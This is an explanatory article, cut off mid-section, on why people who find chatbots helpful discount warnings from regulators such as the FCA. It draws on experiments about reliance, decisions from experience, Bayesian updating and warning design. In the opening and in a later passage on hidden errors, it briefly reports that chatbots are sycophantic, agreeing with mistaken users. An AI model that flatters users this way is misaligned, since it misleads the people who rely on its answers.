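# Why users discount third-party warnings about AI tools they find helpful

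## What a warning about an AI tool is meant to change

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions fluently but are sometimes wrong. They also tend to agree with users who are mistaken, which researchers call sycophancy. Regulators, courts, teachers and professional bodies warn the public about these faults. Many people who find a chatbot useful hear the warnings, and may well agree with them, but keep using the tool as before. Researchers have several explanations for this and a growing number of experiments to test them against.

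Suppose a 30-year-old woman has recently started investing. Over two months she has asked a chatbot twenty questions about fund charges, bonds and the small print of a prospectus, and as far as she can tell, all the answers were good. Then she comes across a real notice from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator. *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, published in 2026, gives five tips for people who use AI with their money. One is to ask the AI where it got its information and then verify it. Another is that they have no safety net if they follow a general-purpose chatbot and things go wrong. The next day she asks the chatbot how much she can pay into a tax-free savings account this year, and it gives last year's limit, which has since changed.

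### Three kinds of notice

The FCA neither makes nor sells the chatbot, so its notice is a third-party warning. A disclaimer comes from the tool's own maker or operator, like the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Companies also publish longer disclaimers on their help pages. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong, and advises people to treat its answers as a first draft. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* similarly advises against relying on Claude alone. A label is any short notice attached to a tool or its output, whoever wrote or required it, so a label may also be a disclaimer.

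Third-party warnings and providers' own disclaimers can overlap. In October 2026 the FCA was urging AI providers to make the limits of chatbots' financial guidance clearer, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). If the providers comply, users will see a disclaimer that an outsider requested.

Most experiments test notices that researchers place inside the chat window. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 American crowdworkers and showed one group a disclaimer under every piece of advice. It began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and said, in the chatbot's own voice, that "I" might not know the full context. That group heard nothing from a regulator or a teacher, and they saw the disclaimer while deciding, whereas the investor read her warning a day earlier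 on another website and has to remember it. A result from the chat window may therefore overstate or understate the effect of a third-party warning. Interpreting any of these experiments requires knowing who appeared to give the warning and whether the researchers recorded what people thought or what they did.

### From doubting an answer to acting on it

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish four steps: skepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance. Nearly all of the 18 studies they tabulate measure reliance, and only two examine skepticism. A warning can change any one of these steps without changing the next.

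Skepticism means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and general skepticism about AI is common. In July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. It found that 73% knew AI can be inaccurate and 86% saw the need to check its sources, yet 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision on AI output alone. Since the last two figures add up to 124%, at least 24% of the sample must have held both opinions. The survey did not test how a warning affects these opinions. But the results suggest how the investor might agree with the FCA's notice, knowing that chatbots make mistakes, and still not doubt the particular figure on her screen.

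A user who does suspect an error can check the answer against another source, but estimates of how often people do this depend heavily on whether researchers ask them or watch them. In the survey behind *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of respondents said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, which covers everything between never and always. Of roughly a thousand respondents, just 14 said they always did so and 39 said they never did. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on a chatbot's references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. For ChatGPT, the rates were about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking, yet satisfaction stayed high.

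Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied real conversations that users had shared or agreed to release. In 368,644 cases where a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, the user asked for grounds or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. The answers were hard to check because 31.9% of them invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The 28.7% figure misses users who checked another site without mentioning it in the chat. It also includes users who typed "Are you sure?", which only asks the chatbot to check its own answer.

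People who try to verify an answer do not always succeed. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could also consult any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Some always checked and some never did, and their existing views of chatbots explained this better than anything about the particular answer. Searching the web did not predict higher accuracy, though consulting another AI source did. The paper also cites earlier experiments by Aslett and colleagues on false news, in which searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. The investor could easily make a similar mistake if she searches for the savings limit, lands on an old page that gives last year's number, and comes away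 more confident than before.

Reliance is whether the answer affects what she decides or does. It can change even if none of the earlier steps goes well. She might be frightened by the FCA's notice, check nothing, and refuse to act on the chatbot's answer. Or she might doubt the figure, mean to check it, run out of time before the deadline and use it anyway. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that reliance is an action and trust an attitude, and that people may rely on a tool for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time. So a study in which warned participants report lower trust has measured a change in attitude, but it has not yet shown that anyone would pay a different sum into the account.

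### Keeping the right answers while rejecting the wrong ones

A warning about a chatbot should produce appropriate reliance, which means that users accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

Suppose she asks ten more questions and the chatbot gets seven right and three wrong. The table shows her behaviour without a warning and three ways a warning might change it.

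| | Right answers accepted (of 7) | Right answers rejected: under-reliance | Wrong answers accepted: over-reliance | Wrong answers rejected (of 3) | Handled well (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Warned, and warier of everything | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Warned, and rejects everything | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Warned, and better at spotting errors | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

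A researcher who counted only over-reliance would call all three warnings successful and rate highest the one that made her reject every answer, even though it reduced her good decisions from seven to three. General wariness and better judgement each halve her over-reliance, but general wariness also makes her reject three sound answers.

Bo and colleagues measure the difference by dividing the share of right advice that people accept by the share of wrong advice that they accept. A ratio of 1 means people accept both equally often. Without a warning, the investor accepts 6/7 of the right answers and 2/3 of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.29. When she grows warier of everything, the shares fall to 3/7 and 1/3, but the ratio stays the same because she is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When she learns to spot errors, the ratio rises to about 2.57.

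The ratio was hard to shift in their experiment. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from a chatbot, and answered again. On logic questions from the American law-school admission test, the advice was right about half the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1%. It would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the correct answer every time they or the chatbot had given it. Of the three changes to the advice that Bo and colleagues tried, only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio. The other two were marking words the model had generated with low confidence and leaving people to work out the final answer from hints. Both helped people resist bad advice but seemed to make them reject some good advice too. None of the three changes raised the ratio on a second task, guessing how many beans or sweets were in a jar.

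The study measured behaviour, which is a strength, but its participants were in a very different position from the investor. They had not already received twenty good answers in a row, and the advice they got was bad about as often as it was good. The wider field has a similar gap. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay people or crowdworkers, often on tasks in which the participants had no stake.

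Most of those experiments ask people for their own answer first, so that someone who already agreed with the chatbot isn't counted as having relied on it. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a chatbot's answer may be partly right, and a user may accept one sentence of it and ignore the next. The table's categories therefore fit a question about a savings limit much better than they fit advice about a career.

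### How large an effect is, and how sure

Studies of warnings usually report an effect size, written *d* or *g*. Researchers calculate *d* by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If unwarned people accept 5 wrong answers on average, warned people accept 4.6, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2. The *g* version corrects a slight overestimate in small samples.

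By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and notes that a small effect on something like suicide rates can matter enormously. He also describes a more intuitive way to read *d*, which here is as the chance that a randomly chosen unwarned person has accepted more wrong answers than a randomly chosen warned one. That chance is 50% if the warning had no effect, about 56% at a *d* of 0.2, and about 71% at 0.8.

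Any such figure comes from a sample, so researchers put a confidence interval around it, a range of plausible values for the true effect. With 100 people in each group and a measured *d* of 0.2, the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.48. That range includes zero, so the warning may have had no effect, or it may have had a nearly medium-sized one. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.11 to 0.29. The 95% means that over very many studies, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect, if the assumptions behind them hold.

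Small trials of warnings are easy to misread, because a warning can work even when a trial finds no significant effect. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists reading "no significant effect" as "no effect" among the common errors. Five studies can each fall short of significance and together make a fairly strong case that an effect exists.

### Four explanations and five questions

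The investor might read the FCA's notice and still pay in last year's limit for several reasons. She may trust the chatbot's twenty good answers over anything an outsider can tell her. She may have skimmed the notice, as she skims every notice of its kind, and not taken in the warning. She may have taken it in but resisted it because she was irritated at being told how to use a tool she likes. Or she may be right to discount it, because the chatbot so rarely errs on her sort of question that checking every answer would be more trouble than the mistakes are.

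All four fit her case, and more than one may be true of her at once. They part company on five questions.

1. Does believing a warning reduce the tool's influence? If inattention is the trouble, someone who takes the warning in should follow fewer wrong answers. If experience outweighs it, she can believe every word and still pay in the wrong sum.
2. Do specific warnings work better than general ones? They should if she is right to ignore the general kind, because "chatbots often give out-of-date tax limits" would show her which answers are worth checking. If she resents instruction, a narrower instruction may be no improvement.
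3. Does it matter who gives the warning? It should matter a good deal if she is resisting the messenger, and much less if she never read the message.
4. Does teaching people about AI change how they use it? An hour's lesson is harder to skim than a notice, so it ought to help with inattention. Against two months of good answers it may do little, unless she sees the tool fail during the lesson.
5. What still works once a user trusts the tool? Depending on which explanation holds, the remedy might be an error she catches herself, a notice that appears only when it matters, advice that leaves the choice to her, or a way of checking that takes five seconds.

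## First view: good experience outweighs what people are told

According to the first explanation, the investor understood the FCA's notice and may have believed it, but she gives more weight to the twenty good answers she has received when she decides whether to act on the next one.

Psychologists who take this view distinguish between decisions from description and decisions from experience. People make the first kind after reading or hearing what could happen and how likely it is, and the second based on outcomes they have lived through. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) treat both description and experience as imperfect ways to learn about risk. People can learn from a description about harms they have never encountered, whereas their experience covers only what has already happened to them. But they learn from experience with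 little effort and without anyone having to convince them.

### Rare harms, read about and lived with

Suppose people can either lose 3 for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2. Hertwig and Wulff report that most people who read this description take the certain loss, while most people who learn about the options by pressing unlabelled buttons and watching what happens prefer the gamble. The readers behave as if the 10% risk were bigger than it is, and the button-pressers as if it were smaller. Across the many experiments of this kind, choices differ between the two ways of learning by about 19 percentage points on average when one option is safe and the other risky, and by 7 points when both are risky.

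Part of the reason is chance. Someone who has done something ten times has a 60% chance of never having met a harm that occurs one time in twenty. Long experience doesn't necessarily correct this, because people may base their decisions on a few recent or similar occasions. A user who has met 25 errors in 500 answers but recalls only five answers at random will remember no errors about 77% of the time. Some psychologists think people instead keep a running estimate, which they adjust after each outcome. *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption* (2022) argues that the clearest evidence for running estimates comes from studies that never systematically compared the assumptions on which the two accounts differ. The dispute matters little for the investor, who has no errors to remember under either account.

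A doctor may go a whole career without seeing a very rare harm. At the low end of the estimates, 2 in every 10,000 children who receive the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella have a seizure brought on by fever. Hertwig and Wulff calculate that a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections for a 50% chance of seeing one such seizure, and 23,024 for a 99% chance. A doctor who relied on her own experience would worry too little about the seizures, while a first-time parent who had only read about them might worry too much and refuse a vaccine that prevents far worse harm.

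People react when the rare harm happens, but the reaction can fade. In one study that Hertwig and Wulff review, young drivers drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision, then partly returned to their old habits. In button experiments, the reaction can also come late. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes how people's sensitivity to a rare event dips for about three choices after it happens, peaks about 12 to 15 choices after it, and then declines.

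### A warning before or after fifty good outcomes

The investor has both a description and repeated experience, but most of these experiments give people only one. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, gave people both and varied which came first.

In their first study, 62 students each chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons, for real money. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky button paid 13 cents, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance on each press of losing $15 instead. The risky button paid about 11.5 cents per press on average, so a player who cared only about average winnings should have pressed it every time.

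Every player received the same warning that each press of the risky button carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15 and that there was no other way to lose money. Half the players read it before their first press, and the rest read it after fifty presses, with a note that it had been true since the beginning. Barron and colleagues excluded the four players who lost $15 from the analysis, so the remaining players who were warned late had seen only small wins.

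By the last fifty presses, both groups had seen the warning and had at least fifty presses of practice. Over those presses, the late-warned players chose the risky button 19% more often than the early-warned players, who chose it 44% of the time. If timing made no difference, a gap this large would turn up less than one time in ten (*p* < 0.10). The usual standard is one in twenty, so the first study was only suggestive. The late warning did have some effect. The late-warned players pressed the risky button 84% of the time before reading it and about 63% afterwards, if the 19% means percentage points.

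The timing of the warning might not have caused this difference, because the early-warned players pressed the safe button more and so saw fewer of the 13-cent wins that might have tempted them back to the risky one. In a second study, Barron and colleagues showed 67 new players what the other button would have paid after every press, so everyone in the analysis saw the same fifty pairs of outcomes. The gap was clearer this time. In the second half, late-warned players chose the risky button 80% of the time, compared with 53% for early-warned players (*p* below 0.01).

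Leaving out the players who lost $15 could also have distorted the comparison, since the players who took the most risks were the most likely to lose. The third study, with 46 people, deducted any loss from the total at the end, so no one experienced a loss during the game and no one had to be excluded. People warned late chose the risky button 71% of the time, compared with 46% for people warned early. This version is the most similar to using a chatbot, whose errors often harm the user only long after the answer.

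The fourth study removed the choices from the first half. Sixty people pressed a third button and watched what the other two would have paid, with no money at stake, and read the warning either before or after this. Once they began choosing for money, the timing of the warning made no significant difference, though sixty people may have been too few to detect a modest effect. Even those warned early chose the risky button 77% of the time, which suggests that hearing a warning early is not enough and that people must have it in mind while they make their first real choices. Barron and colleagues connect this with a trial by Downs and colleagues of an interactive DVD about sexually transmitted diseases, which paused for teenage girls to say what they would do. The DVD reduced risky behaviour more than a book with the same information.

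In the fifth study, 50 people read a complete description of both buttons but had no practice. When they had to pick one button for all 100 plays, 28% picked the risky one. When they could divide the plays, they gave it 24% of them. Barron and colleagues take this as the best guide to what people want when they know the facts. If they are right, an early warning moves people towards their own preferences, and a late one leaves them taking more risk than they would like. Readers overweight rare losses, so the description may have scared these people off a good bet, but Barron and colleagues answer that people who choose for many plays at once usually lean towards the option with the higher average payoff. Turning down the bet was also ordinary caution, because a hundred risky presses give a 90% chance of earning $13 instead of $10 and nearly a 10% chance of losing at least $15.

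Barron and colleagues then used the choices from the first three studies to work out why timing mattered, and found two effects. The primacy effect is that people give a warning more weight when it comes at the start of their decision-making. The initial-history effect is that an early warning changes people's first choices, and people tend to repeat what they have just done. Immediately after the late warning, the initial-history effect explained about 80% of the gap between the groups, but most of this effect faded within 25 presses. Over the whole second half, the primacy effect accounted for 70% to 90% of the gap. It began as a difference of only about 7 percentage points in people's inclination to take the risk, but each risky choice made another more likely, which widened the difference to around 20 points.

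The FCA's notice reached the investor after she had formed her view of the chatbot and her habit of using it. But her case differs from the players' in ways that could make a late warning weaker or stronger. The experimenters who warned the players had built the game and knew the exact odds, which makes their warning an unusually frank disclaimer. The FCA was a third party and quoted no odds. Barron and colleagues also point out that the choice between their two buttons was close, and they expect timing to matter less when people can easily tell which option suits them.

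### Patients, prescriptions and downloads

Before running their experiments, Barron and colleagues had collected real cases in which experienced users seemed to disregard a warning. The painkiller Vioxx had been on sale for almost three years when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added its strongest warning, a black box on the label. Even after the manufacturer withdrew the drug, an estimated 2.25 million people kept taking it until their prescriptions ran out. When the American record industry began suing people who shared music online, downloading fell by 14%, but the average number of files per downloader rose from 59 to 63, perhaps because the people who stopped were light users.

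In 1995, the FDA ordered a black-box warning for cisapride, a stomach drug that could cause life-threatening heart rhythms in patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines. According to Barron and colleagues, use then rose by 2% among repeat users and fell by 17% among first-time users, much as one would expect from the primacy effect.

The study they cite for those figures, *Contraindicated use of cisapride* (Smalley, Shatin and colleagues, 2000), reached a bleaker conclusion about a later step. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning and the manufacturer wrote to doctors about it. Smalley and colleagues compared records from the year before and the year after in two managed-care organisations and a state Medicaid programme, covering more than 20,000 users in each year. The share of users who should not have been on the drug fell from 26% to 24% in one organisation,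 from 30% to 28% in the other and from 60% to 58% in Medicaid. The reductions among new users were also minor, and the study concluded that the FDA's action had made no material difference.

Both sets of figures could be right, because Barron and colleagues describe how many people took cisapride, whereas Smalley and colleagues measured how many of the people taking it were in danger from it. Doctors may have started fewer patients on the drug without getting any better at identifying those it could harm. In the chatbot example, people would be warier in general without judging any better. The case therefore only weakly supports the idea that a warning works on newcomers.

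Prescriptions also differ from the button game in that the regulator warns the doctor, while much of the good experience is the patient's. A patient who has taken a drug for a year without trouble has learned something about her own heart, so it may be sensible for her to keep taking it. The players learned nothing comparable from their fifty wins, because the odds were the same for everyone. Barron and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but add that people tend to read too much into such luck, as when someone who has not become pregnant after unprotected sex decides that she must be infertile.

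A late official warning can also coincide with a large drop in use. *Impact of Safety Warning on Domperidone Prescribing for Geriatric Patients* covers another stomach drug, on which the South Korean authorities took action in 2014. In insurance records, the share of older patients who received it fell from 15.8% in 2011 to 0.9% in 2016. But regulators can also restrict a drug, and comparing two years so far apart cannot separate the effect of a warning from the effect of any restrictions that came with it.

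### What twenty good answers are worth

The good answers the investor has received are evidence, and she should take them into account. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in light of new evidence, gives a benchmark for how much they should reassure her.

Suppose that at the outset she thinks it equally likely that the chatbot makes a serious error in 2% of uses or in 0.1% of uses. If the true rate is 2%, the chance of twenty clean answers in a row is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 66.8%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is about 98.0%. Her belief in the 2% rate should therefore fall from 50% to

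0.668 ÷ (0.668 + 0.980) ≈ 40.5%.

That is a small change after two months of good service, because two-thirds of the people who used the worse chatbot twenty times would, like her, have had no problems.

The calculation also assumes that she notices every error. If she notices only one in four, a chatbot that errs in 2% of uses will appear to err in 0.5% of them, and one that errs in 0.1% will appear to err in 0.025%. The chance of twenty apparently clean answers is then 90.5% at the higher rate and 99.5% at the lower, so the probability she assigns to the 2% rate falls only to 47.6%. The table extends the calculation to longer records.

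| Uses with no error noticed | Belief in the 2% rate if she notices every error | If she notices one in four | If she notices none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 40.5% | 47.6% | 50% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 12.8% | 38.3% | 50% |
| 200 | 2.1% | 27.8% | 50% |

A user who never notices errors learns nothing from a clean record, however long, because she would have had the same record with a reliable chatbot or an unreliable one.

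The answer depends on which error rates the investor thought possible at the start. Suppose she saw a 50% chance that the chatbot was wrong one time in five, in ways she would spot. Twenty good answers would cut that chance to about 1%. These answers are therefore strong evidence against frequent, obvious errors but weak evidence against rare or hidden ones. Hertwig and Wulff make a similar calculation for people living in the danger zone around Vesuvius, using Laplace's formula. If someone starts with no idea how often a thing goes wrong and then sees it go right *n* times, the chance that it goes right next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Each day counts separately, so after twenty quiet years a resident can be almost certain that tomorrow will be quiet. The investor has only twenty answers, so her result is 21 ÷ 22, which leaves a chance of about 4.5% that the next answer is wrong.

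Chatbot errors are easy to miss. In the button game, the $15 loss appeared on the screen, or at the latest when the player collected the money. But if a chatbot gives an investor last year's savings limit, the figure looks just like this year's, and she will learn of the mistake months later, if at all. A sycophantic answer is even harder to catch because it agrees with what she already thought. Checking would expose some of these errors, but users who trust a tool have little reason to check it.

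*The Future of Decisions From Experience* (Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues, 2023) lists delayed feedback among the main differences between button experiments and real decisions. Another difference is that people interpret their experiences. Floods change how people respond to climate change only if they blame the flood on climate change. Similarly, a user who blames a bad answer on her own clumsy question may not change her opinion of the chatbot. The paper also gives a reason for caution about comparing the experiments with real decisions. It describes investing as one of the closest real-life counterparts to the button tasks, yet stock-market investors seem to like shares with a small chance of a very large gain, while people in the experiments tend to avoid such options.

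People who have noticed an error hold different opinions from those who haven't. *Is googling risky?* (2023) surveyed about 3,700 people on web search. Of those who said they had received wrong or misleading information from a search engine, 51.4% saw that as a risk of searching, compared with 19.9% of those who said they had not. The survey involved no warning and measured only opinions. Noticing errors may also not be the cause of the difference, since people who expect errors are more likely to spot them.

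Bayes' theorem also implies that the order of the evidence should make no difference, and Barron and colleagues used this as the standard for their experiments. Suppose the investor would notice any error a chatbot made, and thinks the FCA is twice as likely to issue its notice if chatbots err in 2% of uses as it would be if they erred in 0.1%. If she reads the notice first and then gets twenty correct answers, her belief in the 2% rate rises to 67% and then falls to 58%. If the twenty answers come first, it falls to 40.5% and then rises to the same 58%. In the first three studies, however, players who got the warning last gave it less weight, even though all the players had the same facts by the halfway point.

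### How much of a warning survives

Warnings keep some influence even after experience contradicts them. In three experiments with American crowdworkers, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*, put labels on buttons that contradicted what the buttons did. One button always paid 2 points. The other was a gamble that paid 5 points 80% of the time, but for some people the label put the chance at 20%. After eighty choices, seeing the result each time, people with the false label took the gamble 80% of the time, compared with 94% for those with an accurate label and 90% for those with no label.

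To estimate how people combined the two sources, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues fitted a model in which the value of an option is a weighted average:

value = *w* × (value according to the label) + (1 − *w*) × (value according to experience).

When they held the weight constant, the best fit for *w* was 0.23. When they let it change, it began at 1, because people had only the label to go on, and settled between 0.15 and 0.30. A rough calculation shows how someone can take a warning into account and still act as if she had never read it. The gamble was worth an average of 1 point according to the label and 4 according to experience. With a weight of 0.23 on the label, the combined value is about 3.3 points, which is still more than a guaranteed 2.

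The label has less influence when the gamble is better, because people who heed it give up more points. In another version, the gamble paid 6 points 80% of the time but was labeled as paying 40% of the time. Over the last twenty choices, people who saw the label took the gamble 97% of the time, the same rate as people who saw no label.

Exaggeration weakened the labels too. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues set up a gamble that paid off half the time and was worth as much on average as the safe button. People with an accurate label took the gamble in 48% of their last choices. A label that gave the chance of a payoff as 25% lowered this to 33%, but one that gave it as 1% lowered it only to 41%, presumably because the players could see that the figure was absurd. Similarly, an outsider who calls a generally reliable chatbot dangerous nonsense may lose the attention of the people who use it most.

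The experiments measured behaviour, with small sums at stake, and the labels came from the people who ran the game. They had also told players that the labels might not match what they experienced and that they should judge each button by what it paid, so some of the discounting was players following instructions. The labels were also false, whereas the FCA's notice is accurate. But a user who has had twenty good answers has trouble telling an accurate warning about a rare error from a false one, because neither matches what she has seen.

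In 2017, Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues reported in *What influences the impact of warning labels in decisions from description-plus-experience* that the amount of practice people had before seeing a warning label made no difference to their choices. This counts against the idea that experience gradually crowds out a warning, because more experience beforehand should then make the warning weaker. The researchers had expected practice to build habits that would be hard for a later label to break. They also found that labels that appeared briefly had the same effect as labels that stayed on the screen.

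This finding may be compatible with that of Barron and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict. Barron and colleagues compared a warning given before any choices with one given after fifty, but did not test whether fifty good outcomes weaken a warning's effect more than ten do. In the 2016 experiments, the influence of experience rose steeply over the first few choices and then levelled off. If that is typical, people would resist a warning about as much after ten good outcomes as after fifty, and the investor would have been hardly more receptive to the FCA's notice after two weeks with her chatbot than after two months.

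### Warnings that increase the risk

Surprisingly, the warning labels in the 2017 experiments could make people take more risks. This may be because stating the odds of a loss can reassure people. A player who reads that a loss comes one time in a hundred may have feared worse odds.

Erev, Aharonov Majar and colleagues (2026), in *Warning*, offer a more general account of how an accurate and useful warning can backfire. They built a simple model from three observations: a warning can draw attention to the behaviour it is meant to prevent; that behaviour is often rewarding, as texting while driving usually is; and people who learn from experience give too little weight to rare outcomes. The model predicts that a warning will backfire at first when people would probably not have thought of the behaviour without it. It also predicts that, with experience, the behaviour will become more common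 if it rarely leads to a loss.

An invented case illustrates the first prediction. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for money questions. Without a warning, 50 of them would think of pasting in their bank statements to get more personal advice, and half of those, 25 people, would do it. If a consumer group warns all 1,000 against it, all of them have the idea. The warning is persuasive enough that only 10% act on it, but that is still 100 people, four times as many as without the warning. The second prediction is that most of those 100 will do it again, because they get better advice and come to no harm.

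Erev and colleagues tested the predictions in three experiments. The first used warnings about risky clicks and supported both predictions. The other two extended the predictions to more complicated situations, with warnings about danger zones and misinformation. The initial backfire should not affect the investor, who was asking her chatbot about money long before she saw the FCA's notice. It is a greater risk when a warning mentions a use that most of its readers have never tried.

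Warnings can also backfire after a delay. In the four studies in *Warnings Can Backfire Over Time*, people saw advertisements for products such as cigarettes and artificial sweeteners, and some of the advertisements included a warning about side effects. People who could buy at once bought less if they had seen the warning. When the product would arrive only three months later, or when two weeks had passed since the advertisement, people who had seen the warning bought more than people who had read only about the benefits. The warnings were part of the seller's own advertisement, so they were closer to disclaimers than to a regulator's warnings. Still, the studies show that a warning can have the opposite effect two weeks later, and most experiments on chatbot warnings measure what people do within minutes of reading them.

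## Second view: warnings are not noticed or are read as routine

Researchers who study warnings on household products and computer screens tend to look for an earlier failure, in how people read or remember the warning. If the investor skimmed the FCA's notice as one more piece of financial small print, or has since forgotten it, she can't weigh it against her twenty good answers.

### From the notice to the action

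*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a model in which a warning travels from a source through a channel to a receiver. The receiver must then pay attention to the warning, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act before she changes her behaviour.

The line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" appears on the investor's screen, under the box where she types her question about the savings limit. OpenAI wrote it, so it is a disclaimer, and how believable people find a warning depends on who they think wrote it. The FCA's notice reached her through a web page a day earlier, which is a disadvantage because warnings work best when they are close to the hazard in time and space. In one study that Wogalter and colleagues cite, 98% of people noticed a warning on the filing cabinet they were working with.

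*Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) divides the next stage, attention, into two steps. The investor's attention has to switch to the warning and then stay there long enough for her to take in what it says. She is looking at the answer, and a line of small, plain type is unlikely to draw her eyes away. People are more likely to notice a warning if it has large print, colour, borders or symbols, or if they have to handle it in order to use the product. There may also be no warning to notice, since chatbots now attach them to medical answers much less often than they did a few years ago.

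At the comprehension stage, Wogalter and colleagues recommend four components: a signal word such as "caution", the hazard, its consequences, and what to do about it. The line under the chat box includes only the hazard, described vaguely. The investor could understand every word without realising that the warning applies to a savings limit that changes from year to year. She could also mistake the admission of possible error for a sign that the tool is honest, as *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests users may do.

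Once she understands the warning, it must fit her beliefs or be strong enough to change them, and here her twenty good answers count against it. Then she must be motivated to act, so looking up the limit has to seem worth the trouble. She opens another website to check only after that. The model can therefore accommodate all four explanations. Good experience weakens a warning at the beliefs stage, resistance weakens it at beliefs or motivation, and a user who is right to ignore a warning stops at motivation. The second view differs in claiming that most warnings fail earlier, at attention or comprehension.

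A warning can fail often even if no single stage loses many people. Suppose each of the five stages from attention to behaviour loses 20% of the people who reach it. Only 33% of people will then act on the warning. If a redesign made everyone notice it, that figure would rise to just 41%, because the other four stages would still lose people.

### What familiarity does to a warning

People who know a product well are less likely to notice, read, recall or obey its warnings. *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* (Conzola, 2003) calls this familiarity effect one of the most consistent findings in the field and reviews the evidence for it stage by stage.

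In a 1986 study by Wogalter, Desaulniers and Brelsford, students rated how familiar and how hazardous 72 types of product seemed, and how willing they would be to read a warning on each. Willingness to read fell as familiarity rose, with a correlation of −0.64 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). When the researchers adjusted for how hazardous each product seemed, the correlation weakened and fell just short of statistical significance. Students were apparently unwilling to read warnings on familiar products mainly because they thought those products were safe, which is close to the first view. The study recorded only what students said they would do.

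A survey of 110 women about toxic shock syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness linked to tampons, is closer to the investor's situation. Women were more likely to notice the warning on the packet if it was there when they first used tampons than if they came across it when switching to a different type. In Barron and colleagues' button game, every player received the warning, but it still had less influence when it came late. The tampon survey suggests that, outside the laboratory, established users may not even see a late warning.

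Behavioural studies give mixed support to the idea that inattention is the cause. In one, 84 students installed a computer disk drive using the owner's manual. Those with more experience of computers, stereos and video recorders were less likely to follow the safety instructions, especially when the warnings appeared only in the manual and not also near the drive. Inattention could explain this, since experienced people often skip manuals. In another study, 40 students with power tool experience cut with an electric chain saw. The half who had used a chain saw before obeyed the warnings less than the other half but recognised the safety instructions just as well, so they had apparently taken the instructions in without following them.

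Immediately after seeing cigarette warnings, smokers recalled more from them than non-smokers did, probably because smokers had seen them so many times before. A heavy user of ChatGPT could probably recite its disclaimer too, but she may not think of it while reading a particular answer. A familiar notice can still remind her. Smith (2010), in *On-product Warnings as Reminders*, found evidence that a warning on a product can make people more careful even when they already know about the hazard. Most of the young investors in the FCA's survey knew that AI can be inaccurate, so a notice under the chat box is more useful as a reminder than as new information.

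### The same warning every day

Habituation means paying less and less attention to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence. Unlike in the familiarity effect, people grow used to the warning itself, whatever they think of the product. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that measured habituation.

In the first study, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days and looked at computer-security warnings mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Each warning appeared four times a day. An eye tracker recorded how many times people's gaze rested on an image, and the average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Activity in the parts of the brain that process images also fell with repetition. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

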